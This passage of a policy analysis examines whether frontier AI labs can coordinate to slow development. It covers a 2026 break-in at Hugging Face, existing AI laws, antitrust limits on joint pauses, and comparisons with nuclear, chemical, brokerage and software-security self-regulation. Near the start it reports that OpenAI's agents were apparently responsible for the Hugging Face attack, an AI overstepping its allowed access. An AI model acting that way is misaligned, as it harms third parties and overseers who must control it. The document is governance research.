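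The timing partly fits. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared eight days later. One signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, cited ExploitGym in her comment as evidence that AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws.

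But the plan for a standards body came earlier. Hassabis published his proposal in mid-July, apparently on July 14, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure. He had already discussed it for months with the administration, rival companies and European officials, and AI executives had pitched a related idea to world leaders at the G7 summit in June.

TechCentral connects the proposal to a different shock, the government order in June that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. It says the industry wanted to prevent another intervention that chaotic. This is the reverse of needing predictable norms first, because the lack of predictability gave the companies a reason to coordinate. However, they wanted to predict the government's actions more than each other's.

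The break-in probably sped up coordination. In the three years before it, the main joint efforts were the Forum and one exchange of tests. In the five months after it, companies or their employees produced the letter, the evaluator pledges, the Accord, the Paris call and the Dumfries principles. But other events added to the pressure, including further hacking incidents and public warnings from two researchers who had left major labs, and nobody can separate their effects from that of the break-in.

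A shock also differs from a norm because it gives labs a motive for care without letting them predict what their rivals will do. In the two-lab game, a frightening accident might turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as a fine would, but a lab that doubted its rival would still rush. A shock could be enough on its own if it made racing look so dangerous that even a leader whose rival was racing preferred to slow down. The temporary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with some movement in that direction, but not with a lasting decision to stop racing.

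The years before July 2026 are the closest thing to a test of norms without a shock. Several companies had published safety policies by 2024, and they shared information and briefly tested each other's models. But they did not slow down together, so published norms alone were apparently not enough for this most demanding kind of coordination. Someone who believes norms must come first could answer that those policies changed too often to count as predictable, and the record does not rule this out.

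### Few cases and recent promises

The eight episodes are not independent tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, or their employees, took part in all of them, and the Accord, the evaluator pledges and the plan for a standards body all took shape within a few weeks in September. If those two companies are unusually willing to cooperate, their record could be a poor guide to what other rivals would do.

Most of the promises are also too recent for anyone to know whether companies will keep them. The first deadlines under the Accord fall at the end of December 2026, and no standards body exists to issue rulings. All eight episodes could count as coordination in the loose sense that rivals agreed to something. If coordination requires a change in conduct, the better-supported cases are the exchange of tests and the arrangements for sharing information, and outsiders can verify only the exchange of tests.

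Announcements can also obscure the real order of events. Hassabis consulted his rivals for months before he published anything, and the companies worked on the Dumfries principles in confidence. They may have reached a private understanding of what each would accept before they announced an agreement, in which case some norms came first but there is no public record of them.

Failures are harder to find than agreements. One failure, the draft executive order, became public, but companies may have dropped other ideas after a single conversation. Fearon's warning about studying only serious negotiations applies here too. No group of frontier developers has publicly agreed on a common slowdown with terms that others can check, so there is little evidence on whether such an agreement would need predictable norms first.

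### Who stayed outside

The membership of these groups overlaps less than the joint statements might suggest.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards body | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
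| Mistral AI and Cohere | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | No | No | No | No |

Companies stay out for different reasons. Musk called Hassabis's framework a good starting point, so xAI may be open to joining a standards body. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" and objected to their writing the rules, but his company signed the Paris call. A body that gave smaller developers a real say might persuade Cohere to join, but Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination itself.

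The Chinese developers are a bigger problem for the insiders. DeepSeek and Zhipu are approaching frontier capabilities, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access. Staged release works partly by keeping a dangerous capability scarce while defenders prepare. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model during that time, that scarcity ends, and the company that staged its release has given up sales for little benefit.

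How much an outsider weakens the case for restraint depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that each developer that rushes has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that a careful one has none. If there are only two developers, the risk falls from 19% to zero when both are careful instead of rushing. If a third always rushes, the other two can still lower the risk from 27% to 10% by being careful. That is a reduction of 17 percentage points instead of 19, so the safety benefit is almost as large. The main change is commercial, because the third developer can take customers from the other two.

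The result is worse if the danger depends mostly on the most capable model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Once the outsider takes the lead, the insiders can no longer reduce the danger by staying slow, so they would have reason to pace themselves only while they were ahead.

Hassabis's proposal would reduce the commercial problem by requiring every frontier model to pass the tests before deployment in the US, wherever it was developed. The requirement would work much like the European solder directive, but it would not protect American developers in other markets. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese companies submit their models.

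Governments have not filled the gap. The US and China, which had both rejected calls to slow down, stayed out of a September declaration calling for common standards and global oversight, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither country signed the Paris call.

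A single capable outsider that refuses external testing could also release Anthropic from its existing commitment to match careful competitors, even if OpenAI and Google had done everything Anthropic asked of them.

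## What the law requires and what it lets rivals agree

A statute can bind developers that would never join a voluntary scheme, and it can let each developer know what its rivals must do before a launch. Competition law limits what developers may promise one another. Both kinds of law affect how well a company can predict what its rivals will do, and both were unsettled in the United States in late 2026.

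### Duties before a launch

The European Union, California and New York each have a law on the most capable AI models. Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Start | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The Commission can move the threshold unless Parliament or the member states object; most other changes need new legislation |
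| EU code of practice | Voluntary, for the same models | Write a safety framework and report on each model to the EU's AI Office before release | Published in July 2025 | The AI Office can organise a review |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
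| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | The legislature; a new state office oversees developers |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU rules but not the two American ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds requirements in a third state.

A rival can predict from these laws that a developer will publish or file certain documents, but it can predict much less about the decisions in them. Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It may change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of the rules in the table requires a fixed wait between testing and launch.

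SB 53 makes a company's promises somewhat more believable, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of that revenue and would hardly offset the gain from launching early. The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less, because a developer can avoid the risk of a fine by promising only to consider stopping at a certain test score, rather than promising to stop.

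The EU code is more detailed, but developers choose whether to sign it. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### A deadline that moved

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI are one test of whether statutes are more stable than company policies. Most of these rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

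Six days before their deadline, companies in the first group got another 16 months. They knew the date might move because the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, but they could not safely stop preparing until the amendment became law. Those that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, and they may reasonably be slower to prepare for December 2027.

Even so, the Act looks more stable than the developers' policies. Lawmakers changed these dates once in two years, after eight months of public debate, while Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years and does not have to give notice. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also began on schedule. This is just one statute, but it suggests that rivals can predict who will change a law, and how, better than when its duties will begin.

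### A federal law that may override the states

American developers cannot yet tell how long the state laws will apply, because Congress can override them with a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the attempts so far to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them.

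The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state then passed a 72-hour deadline, the original bill would have blocked the state's deadline, while Trahan's version would allow it.

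*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to include language on containing AI systems.

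Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. A developer planning a model for 2028 can be fairly confident that it will have to disclose its safety practices and report incidents, since the state laws and the federal bill cover both. It cannot yet know the deadlines or who will audit it.

### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

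Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A court must find an agreement before it can find a breach of Section 1. If two labs each decide alone to delay a model, they have not made an agreement, even if each has watched the other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a breach.

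If there is an agreement, the court applies one of two main standards. Under the per se rule, it finds the agreement illegal without examining its effects or the reasons for it. This rule usually covers agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

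An agreement's benefits have to be benefits for competition, which is a problem for safety agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert comments, one contributor argues that this decision may prevent courts from offsetting lost competition with gains in safety.

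Labs could reply that testing makes a model better for its buyers, which is an ordinary benefit of competition. That argument works for the risk that a model gives customers bad medical advice, but it is weaker for the risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid, because most of the victims would not be customers.

A few output restrictions fall outside the per se rule because the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, cannot stage a match without agreeing on some rules. But AI developers already sell models without an agreement to pause, so they would find it hard to argue that their product depends on one.

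The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the damages. Two existing mechanisms reduce the risk for companies that want to work together:

- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research and standards work under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit their liability to the actual damages. Felstead thinks that the Act would probably cover jointly designed safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products, so it probably would not protect a joint pause.
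- **A business review letter** tells companies how the Justice Department would probably respond to a plan before they carry it out. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, warn that it might, or decline to answer. A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

### Incident reports, common tests and slowdowns

Rivals take the least legal risk when they share incident data. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that well-designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports about AI models' vulnerabilities, misuse and defences. A lab could safely tell a rival that a certain prompt gets past its filters. But if it added that it would therefore delay its launch from April to June, the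 rival might relax its own schedule, and a court could see the exchange as a way of reducing competition.

Courts would probably judge an agreement to use a common test under the rule of reason. The main danger is that the test shuts out other companies. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, observes that a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model passes it. If three large labs agreed on a test that takes 20 engineers two months, they would hardly notice the extra work, but a start-up with 40 engineers would lose half of them for that time. Labs could more easily defend a test that they published in advance, opened to everyone and made affordable for small companies.

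What labs agree to do with a model that fails the test also matters. Labs that agree only to run the test and publish their scores can each still decide when to launch. But an agreement to withhold every model that scores below 80 restricts what they sell and begins to resemble a joint slowdown.

A joint slowdown would be the hardest of these agreements for labs to defend. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat it as an output restriction, and that if the court applied the per se rule, a good safety reason would be unlikely to save the agreement. The firm distinguishes between promising to slow capability work collectively and promising to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally much safer, but it gives labs no information about how fast their rivals will go.

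Labs therefore face a trade-off, because the more clearly a pacing agreement sets out what rivals can expect from each other, the more easily a plaintiff can describe it as a restriction on output. Amodei has suggested that labs might coordinate on how much computing power they use in training. A numerical cap would help them agree on what counts as a breach, and an outside evaluator could check compliance, but the cap would also look a lot like a production quota.

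### Four ways to pause

Legal exposure changes with the form of an arrangement, as a scheme proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) shows. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops working on it. The others hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has investigated the problem and put adequate safeguards in place.

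Suppose lab A finds that its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, while lab B is training a similar model. The table shows why lab B would pause in each of the four versions, along with Felstead's assessment of the legal exposure.

| Version | Why lab B pauses | Who checks | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Lab A publishes its result, and the public puts pressure on lab B | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Low, if lab B really decides alone |
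| Pausing agreement | Lab B has a contract with lab A and other developers | The developers, who can impose contractual penalties | High, with a considerable risk of the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Lab B has promised an auditor to pause if any participant's model fails | The auditor | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | The law requires it | A regulator | None for obeying the law |

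Voluntary pausing is the legally safest option developers can arrange themselves, but it gives rivals the least to rely on, because lab B may pause for a week, a year or not at all. Under a contract, lab A would know what lab B had promised and could seek a penalty if lab B broke that promise. Only a legal requirement combines a firm obligation with low antitrust risk. For joint slowdowns in the United States, this favours the enforcement-first answer, since the government may have to impose or approve a rule before rivals can safely agree to follow it.

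Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is close to the best compromise between what would be useful and what developers would accept, though they want legal requirements eventually. They also suggest that each developer could sign a separate pausing agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, which they imagine would avoid the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. The idea seems optimistic, because courts can find an agreement between competitors when each signs a similar contract with the same middleman and knows the others are doing so too. Felstead raises a similar concern about the auditor, because one lab's failed test would restrict another lab's output.

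The law also limits how developers can punish a breach. Alaga and Schuett advise them not to retaliate against companies that refuse to take part. If several cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to a developer that broke a pause, their boycott would be an agreement between competitors. But a lab can decide alone to return to full speed when a rival does, because that is ordinary competition. Antitrust law therefore permits the grim trigger but makes a joint boycott legally risky, even though a boycott would be less dangerous than a renewed race.

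Even a public offer to cooperate may create legal risk. In 2006, the FTC acted against Valassis, a maker of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive signaled on a call with investors that it would compete less for a rival's customers if the rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A lab that announced it would delay its next model if its rivals delayed theirs would be making a similar offer, though for a better reason. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is probably legally safer, because it depends on their safeguards rather than their release dates.

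A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same issue. OpenAI says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without the other company's consent, but Felstead argues that it would presumably need that consent to assist, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

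Changing American law would not be enough, because EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Labs that sell in both markets could receive a US waiver and still have to justify their pause under EU law.

### The dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination on pace would be legally difficult without its support. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

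Supporters of new legislation mostly ask for less than that. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, back a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed protection for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort more cautiously. As described, the proposal would protect discussion of these dangers but not an agreement to slow down.

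Felstead would go further and amend the research act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. This would give labs a predictable procedure for beginning and ending a pause, though they would not know which capability might trigger the next one.

Others think existing law is enough. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks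 companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to mean different things by coordination. The talks Lehane described appear to have been about safety in general, not a joint slowdown. Existing law probably allows labs to exchange incident reports and design tests, but probably does not allow them to agree to limit their pace. People who say that current law suffices therefore have to argue either that labs do not need to slow down together or that a regulator should make them slow down. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection takes the second position and calls for regulation before release.

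The third camp suspects the companies' motives. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accuses the leading labs of forming a cartel, objects to the waiver in the same article. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some lawmakers also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

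Ferguson makes a good point about combining a pause with a new law. If the leading labs pause for six months while a newcomer, nine months behind, keeps working, the newcomer ends up only three months behind. If a new law also makes the newcomer spend six months getting approval, it ends up still nine months behind, and the leaders keep their full lead despite pausing. Customers, meanwhile, have waited six months longer for better models.

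Companies could also abuse a genuine safety scheme. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger pauses to delay its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. They suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection. These risks count against letting companies decide alone when to pause, but much less against sharing incident reports.

Most of the Chamber's contributors reject a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. The contributors come from across the political spectrum but are not a representative sample. One prefers guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when it becomes outdated, though companies had recently discovered that this is also a drawback.

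The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The guidelines had included "safety zones", such as one for collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The leading labs would probably not have qualified, but the guidelines at least explained how the agencies would analyse an agreement. Ferguson announced an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, saying that businesses needed "transparency and predictability from enforcers more than ever" (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on a replacement in July.

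### Has the law stopped anyone?

Legal doubt could plausibly prevent useful work that is probably lawful. Suppose testing a rival's unreleased model is worth $20 million to a lab, but its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will find the arrangement illegal and award damages. If the actual damages were $200 million, the lab would owe three times that, or $600 million. Its expected loss would be 5% of that, or $30 million, so it would not run the test. If the research act limited its liability to the actual $200 million, the expected loss would fall to $10 million and the lab would go ahead. Legal fees and bad publicity, which this example leaves out, would make the lab more cautious.

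There is much less evidence that antitrust uncertainty has actually limited safety collaboration. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange of tests to released models because they feared regulators. That is a guess, and there are other good explanations. For example, a rival's testers could learn valuable secrets from an unreleased model. Anthropic has asked for clearer antitrust rules, which shows that it considers the uncertainty a problem, but not that the uncertainty stopped a particular project.

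The timing also counts against a strong deterrent effect. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against Chinese companies that copied their models. The head of the antitrust division at the time declined to comment specifically but said his team monitored this. By September, the same three companies were planning a standards body without a waiver. They might have done more under clearer rules, but they evidently did not need those rules to start cooperating.

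A joint slowdown carries much greater legal risk, and no group of frontier developers has publicly agreed to one. Antitrust law may be one reason, but labs may also distrust each other, disagree about the danger or expect to gain by racing. Zuckerberg and Huang oppose coordinated restraint for their own reasons. A company that does not want to slow down could also use the law as an excuse.

To help settle whether the law is what prevents a joint pause, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The plan would name the tests, the auditor, the longest possible pause and the conditions for resuming work. If the department objected and the labs then dropped a plan they had been ready to carry out, that would be strong evidence that the law was the obstacle. If it raised no objection and they still did not pause, the obstacle would more likely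 be their incentives, their distrust of each other or the remaining risk of private lawsuits.

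## What other industries' institutions show

Nuclear utilities, chemical makers, stockbrokers and software companies all depend partly on the conduct of firms they do not control. Each industry found a way to influence that conduct, but the order of events differed from one industry to the next. Nuclear utilities set up an inspectorate before it had an inspection method. Chemical makers published a code years before outside checks became mandatory. Stockbrokers' rules bound the whole trade only after Congress gave a private body legal force. In software, one team set a deadline and other companies adapted to it. Because these four cases were hand-picked, they can show that each order is possible, but not how often it works.

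### Inspectors from other power plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to also police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked about thirty years after its founding.

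INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and another week or two reviewing its findings.

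Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The public never saw the grades, but INPO told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

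Utilities also had a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, but a claim that strong needs a better source. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, more cautiously lists insurance rates among the pressures on plants to improve. Ellis, who used to run INPO, also says that membership was mandatory from the start because industry leaders gave the utilities an ultimatum.

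The utilities joined INPO before they knew how it would judge them. INPO developed its inspection process only a few years later, after studying what needed inspecting. INPO and the utilities then wrote standards together, which Ellis compares to an "open book quiz". The utilities' decision to join so early counts against the claim that rivals need a settled norm before they can cooperate, though federal safety rules already set a minimum for every plant.

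Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it and there is no comparison group. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group POGO on a two-year investigation, concluded that the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, had let significant safety problems fester for years. INPO may have worked despite a lenient regulator, or the industry's record may have been less impressive than its admirers thought.

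### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984, a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to take part.

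The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper, as King and Lenox point out. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel members but had not done so, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

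King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the toxic-release reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

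Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

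A comparison with the years before 1990 supports the same conclusion. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. But King and Lenox also suspect that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones.

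The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had more serious accidents than others, 1.6 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.1. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been keener to join, so the paper estimates what would have happened to the same plants without the programme. By that estimate, the programme cut accidents from 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it assumes that the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's emissions affects whether it joins but has no direct effect on accidents.

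Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found that the programme did not reduce pollution. They attribute the difference to what companies stood to gain. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can often prevent accidents by being more careful. Cutting pollution may require new equipment, and the law left several of the pollutants unregulated. If this is right, the code worked only where companies already had a financial reason to take care, as we would expect from the incentives-first answer.

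The association later tried to make Responsible Care stricter. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme would require outside verification. From 2005, members needed outside certification for Responsible Care itself.

Certification made no measurable difference on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect.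 But a certifier who checks whether a company has a management system may learn little about how much it pollutes, and the auditors AI companies are hiring under the White House Accord could have the same problem.

Of the four cases, Responsible Care comes closest to testing published norms without enforcement, and its pollution results count against the view that such norms are enough. A supporter of the norms-first answer could fairly reply that the codes didn't make the behaviour that mattered predictable. A company knew that its rivals would have a waste-reduction programme, but not whether they would reduce much waste.

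### A private regulator with a law behind it

According to Stan, the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The resemblance may be superficial, because FINRA's power comes largely from federal law.

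The Maloney Act of 1938 allows an association of securities dealers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline its members. The SEC approves most of the association's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join. FINRA, an association registered under the act, can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm loses most of its business because it can no longer deal with the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models.

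Investment bankers drew up rules of fair practice in the early 1930s under a New Deal statute, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. They tried to keep the rules going voluntarily but could not bind dealers who stayed out. Congress then passed the Maloney Act, and the bankers' organisation became the forerunner of FINRA. The early code probably gave the new regulator something to build on, which is evidence that norms help, but it took a statute to extend them to unwilling firms.

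Public supervision also protects a private regulator from some legal challenges. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had authority over them. A purely private AI body that limited the pace of development would have no such defence. Supervision restricts the regulator too. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

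In 2004, the SEC started a voluntary supervision programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the National Commission recounts.

### A deadline that one team set

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including rivals' products. It reports each flaw to the company responsible, which then has 90 days to release a fix. After that, the team publishes the technical details whether or not a fix exists.

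Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) explains why it stopped letting software companies choose when to disclose security flaws. Google's researchers had let companies choose for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

The deadline has stayed at 90 days, but the team has changed related terms several times. Willis (2020) and Willis (2025) announced two of the changes below, and ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported the 2021 change.

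| Year | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A 14-day extension if a fix is due soon after the deadline | To fit companies' regular update schedules |
| 2020 | Details stay private for the full 90 days even if the fix comes early, unless both sides agree otherwise | To encourage thorough fixes |
| 2021 | If a fix arrives in time, details come out 30 days after it | To give users time to install it |
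| 2025 | Within about a week of a report, the team names the company, the product and the deadline | To alert others who will need to pass on the fix |

The 2020 change applied only to flaws reported from January 1 of that year, so companies could know the terms before they had to meet them. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the early announcements introduced in a later revision, although they contain no technical details.

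Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* reported that when Project Zero announced the 2020 change, the team said 97.7% of flaws had been fixed under its policy. By July 2025, the figure was 95.5% over the team's lifetime and 96.9% since the extension became available in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws in the later period, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix.

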